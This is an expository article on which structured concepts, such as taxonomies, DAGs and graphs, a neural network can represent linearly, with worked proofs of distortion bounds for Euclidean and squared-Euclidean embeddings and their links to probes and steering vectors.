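# Geometric limits on which structured concepts a neural network can represent linearly

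## What does it mean for a network to represent a structure linearly?

The linear representation hypothesis says that a neural network encodes concepts as directions in activation space, the vector space whose points are the network's internal states. Where this holds, simple linear algebra can detect or change a concept inside a network, and several tools for interpreting and supervising language models depend on this. Most of the concepts that researchers have tested stand alone, such as whether a text is in French. Taxonomies, causal graphs and preference orderings are harder cases because each is a system of relations among many items. How accurately such a system fits into a flat space, and in how many dimensions, is a mathematical question, and theorems on distances, matrices and orderings answer much of it.

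### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a list of d numbers for each token. This list is the token's activation at that layer, and it is a point in R^d. The dimension d is often in the thousands. It is 4,096 in LLaMA-2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023.

The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is older than large language models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so adding one fixed vector to the vector for a male word gives a result near the vector for its female counterpart. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces the current wording of the idea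 to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who wrote that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two readings of the claim that a network's features are directions. The weak reading is that some of the features are directions, and the strong reading is that all of them are. Smith considers the weak reading well supported and the strong one speculative, since finding many linear features is little evidence that there are no nonlinear ones. Lee and colleagues go further and list counterexamples to the strong reading, including the days of the week, which lie around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. But a feature can be linear and still need more than one dimension, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a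 Group Action*. The circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so it is a counterexample only to the version in which each concept has a single direction.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) instead distinguish three meanings of "linear representation". In the subspace form, pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as king/queen and man/woman, have parallel difference vectors. In the measurement form, a linear function of the activation gives the probability of the concept, such as the probability that the output will be in French. In the intervention form, adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept without changing others.

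For yes-or-no concepts with word pairs of this kind, Park and colleagues proved that the three forms hang together at a model's last layer. There the model has an activation λ(x) for the text x so far and a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Dividing two such probabilities and taking the logarithm gives

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ(x) · (γ("queen") − γ("king")).

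If the differences between female and male words all point along one vector g, then λ(x)·g gives the log-odds of the female word over the male word in every pair, up to a positive factor that varies with the pair. The subspace form therefore implies the measurement form. Intervening on gender requires a vector s with s·g > 0 and with s·g′ = 0 for the vector g′ of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language. Adding s to λ(x) then raises the odds of the female word without changing the odds of French against English.

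Park and colleagues found such directions for various concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. However, the proof depends on the last layer's formula. So does the proof in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) that learning to predict the next word promotes linear structure. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues consider the reason an open problem.

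In practice, the measurement form corresponds to a probe, a small model trained on a network's activations to predict some property. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini models. The simplest type, a linear probe, takes the inner product of a learned vector w with each token's activation, averages the results over the tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

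The intervention form corresponds to a steering vector, which is added to a running model's activations to shift its behaviour. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) compute theirs as the average difference between activations on contrasting pairs of examples, and note that the effect varies markedly between concepts. An activation monitor is a classifier that takes a model's activations as input and flags signs of undesirable behaviour. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) explain the hope that these signs are easier to detect in activations than in the text alone, though recent studies have begun to question this.

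A probe's w and a steering vector are both lists of d numbers, but Yao and colleagues show that they are different mathematical objects. Suppose we change coordinates by doubling the first coordinate of every activation. In two dimensions, the steering vector (1, 1) must then become (2, 1) to make the same change, while the probe vector (1, 1) must become (1/2, 1) to give the same score. Converting one into the other requires an inner product, which defines length and angle, and Park and colleagues show that the training objective does not determine which one to use.

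The linear representation hypothesis has so many versions that citing it without specifying one can mean very little. Lee and colleagues counted five papers that used the phrase up to the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025, and a substantial fraction of them assumed the hypothesis to justify a linear method. Results also depend on details that a loose statement of the hypothesis leaves out, such as the choice of test and labels. GloVe, a set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. Linear probes on a network trained on records of the board game Othello told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours".

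Lee and colleagues therefore propose that researchers state the model, the layer, the exact definition of the feature and the dataset with every claim. Researchers should also state whether the claim is about formation (some linear function recovers the feature, within a stated error) or use (changing the representation changes the output to match). Geometric limits apply first to formation, because they limit what a given type of readout (the rule for recovering a concept or relation from activations) can recover from any possible set of points.

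### From concepts to relations

"This text is about birds" is a one-place concept because it is true or false of a single text, and so of a single activation. "A robin is a bird", "A causes B" and "voters prefer A to B" each relate two items in a definite order.

A network that only adds concept vectors together loses their order. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck and a capybara. The sum of their vectors can represent a scene with both animals, but it is the same whether the duck is on the capybara or the capybara is on the duck. A network could preserve the order by applying a different matrix to each vector before adding, which gives Ax + By. It could also leave the items at separate tokens, in which case only the two activations together represent the relation.

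Relations can hold between concepts, too. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) call one attribute subordinate to another when every word that has the first also has the second. For example, "dog" is subordinate to "mammal". They needed a new definition of a linear representation for this because "animal", unlike "male", has no natural opposite to pair it with. A taxonomy is a collection of such relations, and representing it linearly means recovering all of them with one rule.

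### Three readouts on a small taxonomy

In an example taxonomy with five nodes, organism has the children animal and plant, and animal has the children bird and fish. The graph distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. In a tree like this one, it is usually called tree distance.

| | organism | animal | plant | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
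| animal | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| plant | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| bird | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| fish | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

If we draw an arrow from each parent to each of its children, the taxonomy is also a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a graph of one-way edges with no loops. A DAG need not be a tree, because a node can have more than one parent. For example, adding a node "aquatic organism" below organism and above fish would give fish a second parent. A node v is reachable from u when a directed path leads from u to v, so bird is reachable from organism but not the other way around. In six of the twenty ordered pairs of different nodes, the second node is reachable from the first. In *Compact Geometric Representations of Hierarchies*, Gokhale, Indyk and colleagues (2026) use reachability to model document search, where a page on poodles is relevant to a query about dogs but a page on dogs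 is generally not relevant to a query about poodles.

Suppose now that a network has one activation for each node. A direction readout, such as a linear probe, projects a single activation x onto a fixed vector w and, for a yes-or-no concept, compares w·x with a threshold. It can answer "Is this an animal?", with yes for animal, bird and fish. Answering "Is this a plant?" requires a different w.

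A distance readout applies a fixed linear map B to two activations and takes the distance, or squared distance, between the results. Its target is the whole table above. Wattenberg and Viégas mention a well-known case in which the relative positions of word activations in the language model BERT recover distances in a sentence's parse tree.

The usual measure of error for such a readout is distortion. Write D(u, v) for the graph distance and f(u) for the point to which B sends the activation of u. Then

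distortion = max [‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / D(u, v)] × max [D(u, v) / ‖f(u) − f(v)‖],

where each maximum runs over all pairs of different nodes. The first factor is the worst stretching and the second the worst shrinking. A change of overall scale cancels in the product, so a distortion of 1 means an exact copy up to scale.

For example, we can place animal at (0, 0), organism at (1, 0), plant at (2, 0), bird at (−1/2, √3/2) and fish at (−1/2, −√3/2), so that organism, bird and fish surround animal at equal angles. All four edges have the correct length of 1, and no pair is too far apart, but some pairs are too close. Bird and fish are √3 ≈ 1.73 apart where the table has 2, and plant and bird are √7 ≈ 2.65 apart where it has 3. The first error is proportionally larger, so the distortion is 2/√3, about 1.15.

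Distance is symmetric, so the distance between animal and bird does not by itself show which includes the other. A dot-product readout can show this because it scores an ordered pair (u, v) by the inner product a_u·b_v, where the vector a_u represents u as the first item and b_v represents v as the second. Gokhale and colleagues require the score to be positive exactly when v is reachable from u, and they give a construction for trees that uses three coordinates.

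Their method is to walk through the tree, down each branch and back up, numbering every arrival and departure in order. Organism gets 1 and 10, animal 2 and 7, bird 3 and 4, fish 5 and 6, plant 8 and 9. One node lies below another exactly when its arrival number falls between the other's two numbers. For a node with arrival s and departure t, let

a = (s + t, −1, −st) and b = (s, s², 1).

The score a_u·b_v then equals (t_u − s_v)(s_v − s_u), which is positive exactly when s_v is between s_u and t_u. The score for (animal, bird) is (9, −1, −14)·(3, 9, 1) = 4. The score for (bird, animal) is (7, −1, −12)·(2, 4, 1) = −2, and the score for (animal, plant) is −6. The construction needs two vectors per node because a single vector would give (animal, bird) and (bird, animal) the same score.

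### Dimension, precision and readout

"This structure has no linear representation" is an incomplete statement, as the direction readout makes plain. Call n points affinely independent when none of them lies in the flat that the others span; three points, for instance, must not share a line, and four must not share a plane. Give each point x_i any label y_i, with +1 for yes and −1 for no, and look for a vector w and a number b such that

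w·x_i + b = y_i for every i.

These are n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. The coefficients in the i-th equation are the coordinates of x_i followed by a 1. Affine independence of the points means exactly that these n rows are linearly independent, so a solution exists for any labels. R^d contains n affinely independent points when d is at least n − 1.

Four dimensions are thus enough for the taxonomy. Put organism at the origin and animal, plant, bird and fish at distance 1 along the four axes. With b = −1, the vector w = (2, 0, 2, 2) picks out the animals, and w = (0, 2, 0, 2) picks out plant and fish, which don't form a meaningful category. All 32 ways of labelling the five nodes are possible. If the nodes lie on a line instead, a threshold can only cut the line in two, so only 10 of the 32 labellings are possible. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a direction readout can reproduce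 any labelling of 4,097 affinely independent points. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) addresses the separate question of how many features such a space can hold at once, and gives a number exponential in the number of neurons.

The equations also assume exact arithmetic. If two activations with opposite labels are a distance ε apart, subtracting one equation from the other gives w·(x_1 − x_2) = ±2, so w has length at least 2/ε. An error of ε/2 in either activation can then move it to the threshold, so noise or rounding can make a labelling useless even when the equations have an exact solution.

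Adding dimensions improves a distance readout only up to a limit, which may fall short of an exact fit. When the n activations are affinely independent, a linear map B can carry them to any arrangement of n points, up to a shift that does not change distances. The readout can therefore achieve the best fit possible in Euclidean space. Since n points span at most n − 1 dimensions, further dimensions cannot improve that fit. For the five-node taxonomy with unsquared distances, the best distortion is greater than 1 in every dimension, even though a direction readout can split the same five activations into two groups in all 32 ways.

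## How badly do hierarchies and other graphs fit ordinary Euclidean distance?

Four nodes of the five-node taxonomy are enough to rule out an exact fit. Animal is one edge away from organism, bird and fish, and these three are two edges away from each other. Suppose a distance readout reproduces these distances exactly. The distance between organism and bird is then the sum of their distances to animal. In Euclidean space this happens only if animal lies on the straight line between them, and since it is equally far from both, it must be the midpoint. If animal is at the origin and organism is at x, bird must therefore be at −x. The same argument puts fish at −x, so bird and fish coincide when they should be 2 apart. This also rules out an exact fit for any root with three children, because the distances are the same.

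Adding dimensions does not help, because the argument uses only the fact that any two points in Euclidean space have exactly one midpoint. Ng (2020) calls this the unique midpoint property in *Metric Embeddings*.

### The best fit for a star

How close can a readout get? Take a root with m children, put the root at the origin and the children at x_1, …, x_m, and choose the scale so that no distance is stretched beyond its correct value. Then each x_i has length at most 1. If the distortion is D, every two children are at least 2/D apart. Expanding the squares gives

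Σ_{i<j} ‖x_i − x_j‖² = m Σ_i ‖x_i‖² − ‖Σ_i x_i‖² ≤ m².

The left side has m(m − 1)/2 terms, each at least 4/D², so

D ≥ √(2(m − 1)/m).

For three children the bound is 2/√3, about 1.155, and an equilateral triangle with the root at its centre attains it. The placement of the five-node taxonomy given earlier has the same distortion, so no placement in any number of dimensions has lower distortion. With ten children the bound is 1.34, and it approaches √2, about 1.414, as the number of children grows. It never exceeds √2, because putting the root at the origin and each child on its own axis always gives a distortion of √2.

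### What one extra parent costs

The calculation for the star uses a general method, which starts with an inequality that the squared distances between points satisfy in every Euclidean arrangement. If the squared graph distances violate this inequality by a factor of D², then every embedding has distortion at least D.

A DAG in which a node has a second parent requires a different inequality. For any four points in Euclidean space, the squares of the two diagonals add up to no more than the squares of the four sides. This holds because, in each coordinate, the sum of the squared sides minus the sum of the squared diagonals is (x_1 − x_2 + x_3 − x_4)², which is never negative.

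Adding "aquatic organism" to the taxonomy as a second parent of fish creates a loop of four edges (ignoring their direction) through organism, animal, fish and aquatic organism. The squared sides add up to 4 and the squared diagonals to 2² + 2² = 8, so the distortion is at least √2. The extra node therefore raises the minimum distortion from 1.155 to at least 1.414.

Longer loops need only slightly more distortion. Jolissaint and Valette (2011), in *Lᵖ-distortion and p-spectral gap of finite graphs*, show that the minimum distortion for a loop with an even number n of nodes is exactly (n/2)·sin(π/n), which is achieved by placing the nodes at the corners of a regular polygon. For the twelve months of the year this is 1.55, and the limit for long loops is π/2, about 1.57. Combining many independent attributes requires more distortion. If m yes-or-no attributes describe each item, and the distance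 between two items is the number of attributes on which they differ, then the 2^m possible items need a distortion of exactly √m.

Matoušek (2013), in *Lecture notes on metric embeddings*, proves that whenever a table of distances has no embedding with distortion D, some inequality of this kind shows it. He also shows that a computer can efficiently find the smallest distortion for any table, to any desired accuracy, if the dimension is unlimited. We can therefore calculate the limit for a particular taxonomy instead of estimating it from a general theorem.

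### The worst case for any graph

General theorems still show how the distortion grows with the size of a structure. In 1985, Jean Bourgain proved that any n points whose distances satisfy the triangle inequality can be embedded in Euclidean space with distortion O(log n), meaning at most a constant times log n.

In the proof Matoušek presents, each coordinate of a point is its distance to a randomly chosen set of points. Moving from u to v changes this distance by at most the distance between u and v, so no single coordinate stretches a distance. The difficulty is keeping u and v from ending up too close together. The proof uses two balls that grow at equal speed around u and v until they touch. If a random set has the right density for the number of points in these balls, then with probability at least 1/12 it hits a smaller ball around one of the two points and misses a larger ball around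 the other. The coordinate then separates u from v by at least the difference between the two radii.

The right density varies from pair to pair, so the construction uses densities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to about 1/n, with on the order of log n random sets at each density. This gives on the order of log² n coordinates, which together stretch a distance by at most the square root of their number, which is of order log n. With positive probability, enough coordinates separate each pair that no distance shrinks by more than a constant factor.

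Some graphs, called expanders, do need a distortion of order log n. An expander has few edges, but separating any set of up to half its nodes from the rest requires cutting a number of edges at least proportional to the size of the set. A large random graph in which every node has three neighbours is almost always an expander.

The proof compares two averages. Let every node have r neighbours. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere, and its largest eigenvalue is r. Write gap for the difference between r and the second-largest eigenvalue. In a family of expanders, the gap stays above some positive constant however large the graphs become. For every placement f of the nodes in a Euclidean space of any dimension,

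mean of ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² over all pairs ≤ (r/gap) · n/(n − 1) · mean of ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² over edges.

It is enough to prove this for one coordinate. Shift the coordinate so that its values x_u add up to zero, and let S be the sum of their squares. The squared differences add up to nS over all pairs and to rS − xᵀAx over the edges. Because the values add up to zero, x is orthogonal to the eigenvector with eigenvalue r, so xᵀAx is at most the second eigenvalue times S. The edge sum is therefore at least gap · S. Dividing each sum by its number of terms gives the inequality. *Linear Cotype Bounds for Nonlinear Spectral Gaps of Scalar Expanders* (2026) studies how the constant changes when the points lie in other normed spaces.

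Suppose that f stretches no distance. Then f maps neighbouring nodes to points at most 1 apart, and the inequality bounds the mean squared distance between the images of all pairs by a constant that does not depend on n. In the graph, however, most pairs are far apart. A node has at most r neighbours, at most r(r − 1) nodes at distance 2, and so on, so it takes on the order of log n steps to reach half of the nodes. The mean squared graph distance is therefore at least of order log² n, and f must shrink the distance between some pair of nodes by a factor of order log n.

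For example, in a graph with a million nodes, three neighbours per node and a gap of 0.17 (close to the largest possible for a graph of this size), at most 393,214 nodes lie within 17 steps of any given node. More than 60% of pairs are therefore at least 18 steps apart, and the mean squared graph distance is over 194. The mean squared distance in the embedding is at most 3/0.17, or about 17.6, so the distortion is at least √(194/17.6), or about 3.3.

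A taxonomy, unlike an expander, can be split into large parts by cutting few edges. In a complete binary tree, where every node above the bottom level has two children, cutting one edge at the root detaches almost half of the nodes. The expander argument therefore gives no useful bound for trees, which fit Euclidean distance much better than expanders do.

### Why deep trees still need some distortion

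Lee, Naor and Peres (2007) recount the two main results in *Trees and Markov convexity*. Bourgain showed in 1986 that the minimum distortion for embedding the complete binary tree of depth k in Euclidean space is of order √(log k). Matoušek later showed that every tree with n nodes can be embedded with distortion O(√(log log n)). The two rates agree because a complete binary tree with n nodes has depth about log₂ n.

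Linial and Saks (2003), in *The Euclidean Distortion of Complete Binary Trees*, prove the lower bound in two pages by finding a large copy of the three-child star in the tree and showing that the embedding distorts it badly.

Let f be an embedding that stretches no distance. Take a node u, a node v that lies ℓ edges below it, and two nodes w and w′ that each lie ℓ edges below v on different branches. Linial and Saks call this a fork. Its centre v is ℓ edges from each of the other three nodes, which are 2ℓ edges from each other. Define the bend of the path from u through v to w as

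bend(u, v, w) = ‖f(u) − 2f(v) + f(w)‖ / (2ℓ).

The bend is zero exactly when f(v) is the midpoint of f(u) and f(w). Subtracting the vector for w′ from the vector for w cancels f(u) and f(v), so the triangle inequality gives

‖f(w) − f(w′)‖ / (2ℓ) ≤ bend(u, v, w) + bend(u, v, w′).

If both paths are nearly straight, w and w′ are close together in Euclidean space even though they are 2ℓ edges apart in the tree. We still need to show that some fork has two nearly straight paths.

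For this, follow one path from the root to a leaf. Define the stretch of a segment of this path as the Euclidean distance between its ends divided by its number of edges. The stretch is never more than 1. The parallelogram law says that for any three points a, b and c,

‖a − 2b + c‖² + ‖a − c‖² = 2‖a − b‖² + 2‖b − c‖².

For a segment of length 2ℓ with midpoint b, dividing this by (2ℓ)² shows that the squared bend equals the average squared stretch of the two halves minus the squared stretch of the whole. So whenever there is a bend, the squared stretch of the whole is lower than the average for its halves, and it can fall only by a limited amount.

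This can be made exact by adding up the squared bends of all segments of length 2, 4, 8 and so on along the path. Each segment is the upper half of at most one longer segment and the lower half of at most one other, so its squared stretch enters the sum with a weight of at most ½ + ½ = 1. If the segment has more than one edge, its squared stretch also enters with weight −1, as a whole, so its net contribution is at most zero. Only single edges can add to the sum, and since the path has k edges, the squared bends add up to at most k. There are k + 1 − 2^i segments of length 2^i, and so on the order of k log k segments in total. The average squared bend is therefore at most of order 1/log k.

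Finally, we choose a fork at random. We pick a path from the root to a leaf by tossing a coin at every node, then pick one of its segments, with ends u and w and middle v. We get w′ by reversing only the turn just below v. The path to w′ is as random as the path to w, so both have the same average squared bend. Some fork has a total squared bend no larger than the average, so both of its bends are at most of order 1/√(log k), and f therefore shrinks the distance between w and w′ by a factor of order √(log k).

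Kloeckner (2013), in *Yet another short proof of Bourgain's distorsion estimate*, reaches the same rate by repeatedly removing nodes from the tree. If a complete binary tree has an embedding with distortion D, then keeping every other generation, and two suitable grandchildren of each remaining node, leaves a complete binary tree of half the depth with distortion at most D − K/D, for some constant K. A tree of depth k can be halved about log₂ k times, and distortion can never fall below 1, so D² must be at least of order log k.

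### How large the distortion is in practice

The bound grows without limit, but extremely slowly. With the constants included, the proof by Linial and Saks shows that distortion is at least ½√(N/k), where N is the number of segments. For a tree of depth 20, N is 54 and the bound is 0.82. Every embedding has a distortion of at least 1, so the theorem rules out no embeddings at this depth, and the three-child star alone gives a stronger bound.

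An explicit embedding shows how well a tree can do. Give every edge of the tree its own axis. A node has a nonzero coordinate only on the edges between it and the root: 1 on the last edge, √2 on the one before, √3 on the one before that, and so on. In the small taxonomy, bird has √2 on the edge from organism to animal and 1 on the edge from animal to bird. (With a 1 in every one of these places, the squared distances would be exact.)

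Moving down one edge adds a new coordinate of 1 and changes each older coordinate from √j to √(j + 1). The squared length of an edge is therefore 1 plus a sum of terms smaller than 1/(4j), for a total of at most 1 + (1 + ln k)/4. If two nodes lie a and b edges below their closest common ancestor, their separate branches alone contribute a(a + 1)/2 + b(b + 1)/2 to the squared distance, which is more than (a + b)²/4. So no distance shrinks to less than half, and the distortion is below √(5 + ln k), whatever the number of children. At depth 20, adding up the exact terms gives a distortion below 2.6.

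| Depth of complete binary tree | Distortion at least | Distortion at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.15 | 2.6 |
| 1,024 | 1.41 | 3.5 |
| 1,048,576 | 2.12 | 4.4 |

The first lower bound in the table comes from the star and the other two from the proof by Linial and Saks.

A depth of 20 thus adds very little distortion to a taxonomy, and tree shape alone does not prevent an approximate fit in flat space. But a distortion of 2.6 would allow the readout to give the same value to a pair of nodes 4 edges apart and a pair 10 edges apart. The construction also uses one dimension per edge, or more than two million for a complete binary tree of depth 20, and a smaller space may force more distortion.

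Depth is the wrong measure of distortion for long, thin trees, since a chain of a million nodes fits on a line exactly. *(β)-distortion of some infinite graphs* (2015) describes bounds that account for this by cutting the tree into downward paths. If every route from the root to a leaf meets at most c of these paths, the distortion is at most of order √(log c). Any tree with n nodes can be cut so that c is about log₂ n, which gives the bound of √(log log n).

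Distortion comes from repeated branching at many scales. Lee, Naor and Peres proved that an infinite tree has an embedding with finite distortion unless it contains complete binary trees of every depth. *Euclidean Embeddings of Acyclic Hypergraph Line Metrics* (2026) proves the same √(log log n) rate for some graphs that are not trees. The nodes of these graphs are groups of items that overlap in a tree-like pattern, and an edge joins two groups that share enough members.

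### The worst pair and the average pair

All of these bounds concern the most distorted pair of nodes, and an embedding can preserve the average distance much better. For example, a complete binary tree can be embedded in a line with the root at 0, every node in the left half at minus its depth, and every node in the right half at plus its depth. No distance grows, and every pair with one node in each half keeps its exact distance. These pairs account for more than half of the total distance in the tree, so the average distance shrinks by a factor of less than 2. But the embedding puts all nodes of equal depth in one half at the same point, which destroys nearly all of the hierarchy. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a readout has recovered a taxonomy, because distant pairs dominate the average and identifying sibling concepts depends on close pairs.

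Expanders embed badly even on average if the edges must keep their length. In the example with a million nodes, the root-mean-square distance in the embedding is at most 4.2, although most pairs are at least 18 steps apart. Enlarging the embedding about fourfold would bring typical pairs closer to their correct distance, but could make the edges about four times too long. Other norms also need many dimensions to keep the average distance from shrinking much. Naor (2016), in *A spectral gap precludes low-dimensional embeddings*, proves that if an expander with n nodes embeds in a normed space without stretching distances, and the average distance shrinks by a factor of at most D, then the space has at least on the order of n^(c/D) dimensions, where c is a positive constant.

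## Why do hierarchies fit exactly once distances are squared?

A distance readout can use squared distance instead of distance. With plain distance, animal had to be the midpoint of three pairs of nodes at once, which is impossible. With squared distance, the same table only requires the edges to be perpendicular to each other. For example, if the edges from organism to animal and from animal to bird are perpendicular and both have length 1, the squared distance from organism to bird is 1² + 1² = 2. A space has as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so with enough dimensions every edge can have its own direction.

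### One perpendicular direction per edge

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, use this idea to embed any tree exactly. They wanted to explain why Hewitt and Manning had found parse trees in BERT's squared distances and not in its plain ones. Their construction puts the root at the origin and gives every other node i a unit vector e_i that is perpendicular to all the others. Each node's position is its parent's position plus its own vector:

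f(root) = 0 and f(i) = f(parent of i) + e_i.

A node is therefore at the sum of the unit vectors for all the edges between it and the root. For the five-node taxonomy, this gives four coordinates:

| | animal | plant | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| animal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| plant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bird | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| fish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Bird and fish differ by 1 in each of the last two coordinates, so their squared distance is 2. Bird and plant differ by 1 in each of the first three, so their squared distance is 3. Organism and fish differ in two coordinates and animal and bird in one, which gives squared distances of 2 and 1. These squared distances all match the distances in the tree.

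To prove that this works for every tree, take any two nodes u and v that are m edges apart. The path between them crosses m different edges. Crossing the edge above node i adds e_i on the way down and subtracts it on the way up, so f(v) − f(u) is a sum of m perpendicular vectors of length 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared length is m.

The distances between points determine their arrangement up to rotation, reflection and shift, so every exact squared-Euclidean embedding of a tree is a copy of this one. Coenen and colleagues add that randomly chosen unit vectors work approximately, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. A system could then place each new child by adding a random unit vector to its parent's position, without using the rest of the tree.

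### Why the power has to be 2

Could a power between 1 and 2 also work? Suppose that ‖f(u) − f(v)‖^p equals the tree distance for some power p, and take a root with k children. With the root at the origin, each child is at distance 1 from it, and the squared distance between any two children must be 2^(2/p). The inequality for stars in Euclidean space limits the average squared distance between k such points to 2k/(k − 1). An exact fit therefore requires

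2^(2/p) ≤ 2k/(k − 1).

With three children, the right side is 3, so any power of about 1.26 or more is allowed. For any given p < 2, the left side is a fixed number greater than 2, but the right side approaches 2 as k grows, so the inequality eventually fails. A power of 1.9, for example, fails once a node has 28 children. Coenen and colleagues use this argument to show that no power below 2 works for all trees.

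Each finite tree also fits exactly at some power slightly below 2. *Comparing the generalized roundness of metric spaces* (2016) recounts the result by Hjorth and colleagues that implies this. Powers above 2 work for every tree, as Schoenberg showed in the 1930s, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the resulting arrangements.

### Coordinates as yes-or-no features

Coordinate i is 1 for node i and all its descendants, and 0 for all other nodes. For instance, the first column of the table is 1 for animal, bird and fish. Every category therefore has a direction readout, which projects onto e_i and compares the result with ½. Depth also has a direction readout, because the sum of a node's coordinates is its number of edges from the root.

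Squared distance in these coordinates counts the yes-or-no features on which two items differ. Bird and plant differ on "is an animal", "is a plant" and "is a bird". This connects distance readouts to the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose that squared distances after a linear map B reproduce the taxonomy exactly. Write x_i for the activation of node i and x_p for that of its parent. Since the arrangement must be a copy of the one above,

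(Bx_i − Bx_p) · (Bx − Bx_root)

is 1 when x belongs to node i or one of its descendants, and 0 otherwise. The vector w = BᵀB(x_i − x_p) is therefore a probe for category i.

Conversely, if every category has a vector w_i that scores its members exactly 1 higher than all other nodes, then the matrix with these vectors as its rows is a suitable B. For a tree, an exact squared-distance readout is therefore equivalent to a set of exact direction readouts, one for each category. If the gap varies between categories, the squared distances still form a tree, but its edges have different lengths, because a gap of g gives an edge of length g².

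The points of an exact squared embedding of a tree are affinely independent, so a direction readout can also pick out groups that are not categories. These groups are harder to separate from the other nodes, however. If each node i has a label y_i of 1 or 0, the vector w that reproduces the labels has i-th coordinate y_i − y_p, where p is the parent of i. This coordinate is zero unless the label changes between the two nodes. If the label changes across k edges, w has length √k, and the gap between the two groups along w is 1/√k. A category changes the label across only one edge, so its gap is 1. The group of plant and fish has a gap of 0.71, and a group of every second node on a path of 100 edges has a gap of 0.1. Small errors in the activations therefore affect categories less than arbitrary groups.

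### Schoenberg's criterion

Trees are not the only structures with an exact squared-Euclidean embedding. Schoenberg found a criterion that decides the question for any table of distances d_ij. Give each item a weight c_i, positive or negative, so that the weights sum to zero. An exact embedding exists if and only if

Σ c_i c_j d_ij ≤ 0

for every such choice of weights, where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Distances that pass this test have *negative type*.

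Baker, Huh and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Lorentzian polynomials and matroids over triangular hyperfields 2*. Suppose d_ij = ‖v_i − v_j‖² for some points v_i, and expand the square in Σ c_i c_j d_ij. The terms with ‖v_i‖² and ‖v_j‖² cancel because the weights c_i sum to zero, which leaves −2‖Σ c_i v_i‖², and this is never positive.

For the other direction, choose one item as a base, number it 0, and define

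G_ij = (d_i0 + d_j0 − d_ij)/2

for all other items. The criterion then amounts to the condition that G is positive semidefinite, meaning that Σ a_i a_j G_ij is never negative for any numbers a_i. Every such matrix is a table of inner products v_i·v_j for some vectors v_i. If the base is at the origin, the squared distance between v_i and v_j is G_ii + G_jj − 2G_ij, which equals d_ij.

In a tree with the root as base, G_ij is the depth of the closest common ancestor of i and j. For bird and fish, it is (2 + 2 − 2)/2 = 1, the depth of animal. G_ij is also the number of features the two items share.

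We can also use the criterion to test plain distance by putting the squared tree distances in the table. Give organism, bird and fish a weight of 1 each and animal a weight of −3. With unsquared tree distances, the pairs among the first three contribute 12 and the pairs with animal contribute −18, so the sum is −6, which satisfies the criterion. With squared tree distances, they contribute 24 and −18. The sum is positive, which again rules out an exact fit with plain distance.

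The same two numbers also give a lower bound on the error. *Negative type and bi-lipschitz embeddings into Hilbert space* (Robertson, 2023) extends negative type to inexact embeddings, building on a theorem by Linial, London and Rabinovich. For any choice of weights, the ratio of the positive part of the sum to the negative part is a lower bound on the distortion of squared lengths. Here the ratio is 24/18 = 4/3, so plain distance has a distortion of at least √(4/3), or about 1.155, which is the exact minimum for this star. In general, reaching the exact minimum can require adding several sets of weights together.

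Squaring also makes the best embedding computable. A squared distance is a linear function of the inner products between points, so upper and lower limits on distances become linear constraints on the positive semidefinite matrix of those inner products. *Computation and Applications of Euclidean and Normed Representations of Massive Data* (Ovsiankin, 2026) uses these constraints in an algorithm that comes within any chosen percentage of the smallest distortion for n items. The algorithm's running time grows roughly as n³.

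### Distances that count features

Any distance that counts differing features has negative type. A yes-or-no feature divides the items into a set A, which has the feature, and the rest. Let its distance be 1 between an item in A and an item outside it, and 0 otherwise. Mathematicians call this a cut distance. If the weights in A add up to s, those outside add up to −s, so

Σ c_i c_j d_ij = 2 · s · (−s) = −2s².

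If we add the distances for several features, these sums add too, so the total still cannot be positive. Each edge of a tree gives one such feature, because removing the edge divides the nodes into two sets.

Graded properties such as size also fit this pattern. We can replace a size with the yes-or-no features "more than 1", "more than 2" and so on. Sizes 3 and 5 then differ on two features, "more than 3" and "more than 4". The ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, therefore also counts the features on which two points differ. *A problem on distance matrices of subsets of the Hamming cube* (2021) notes that every set of points with this distance has negative type.

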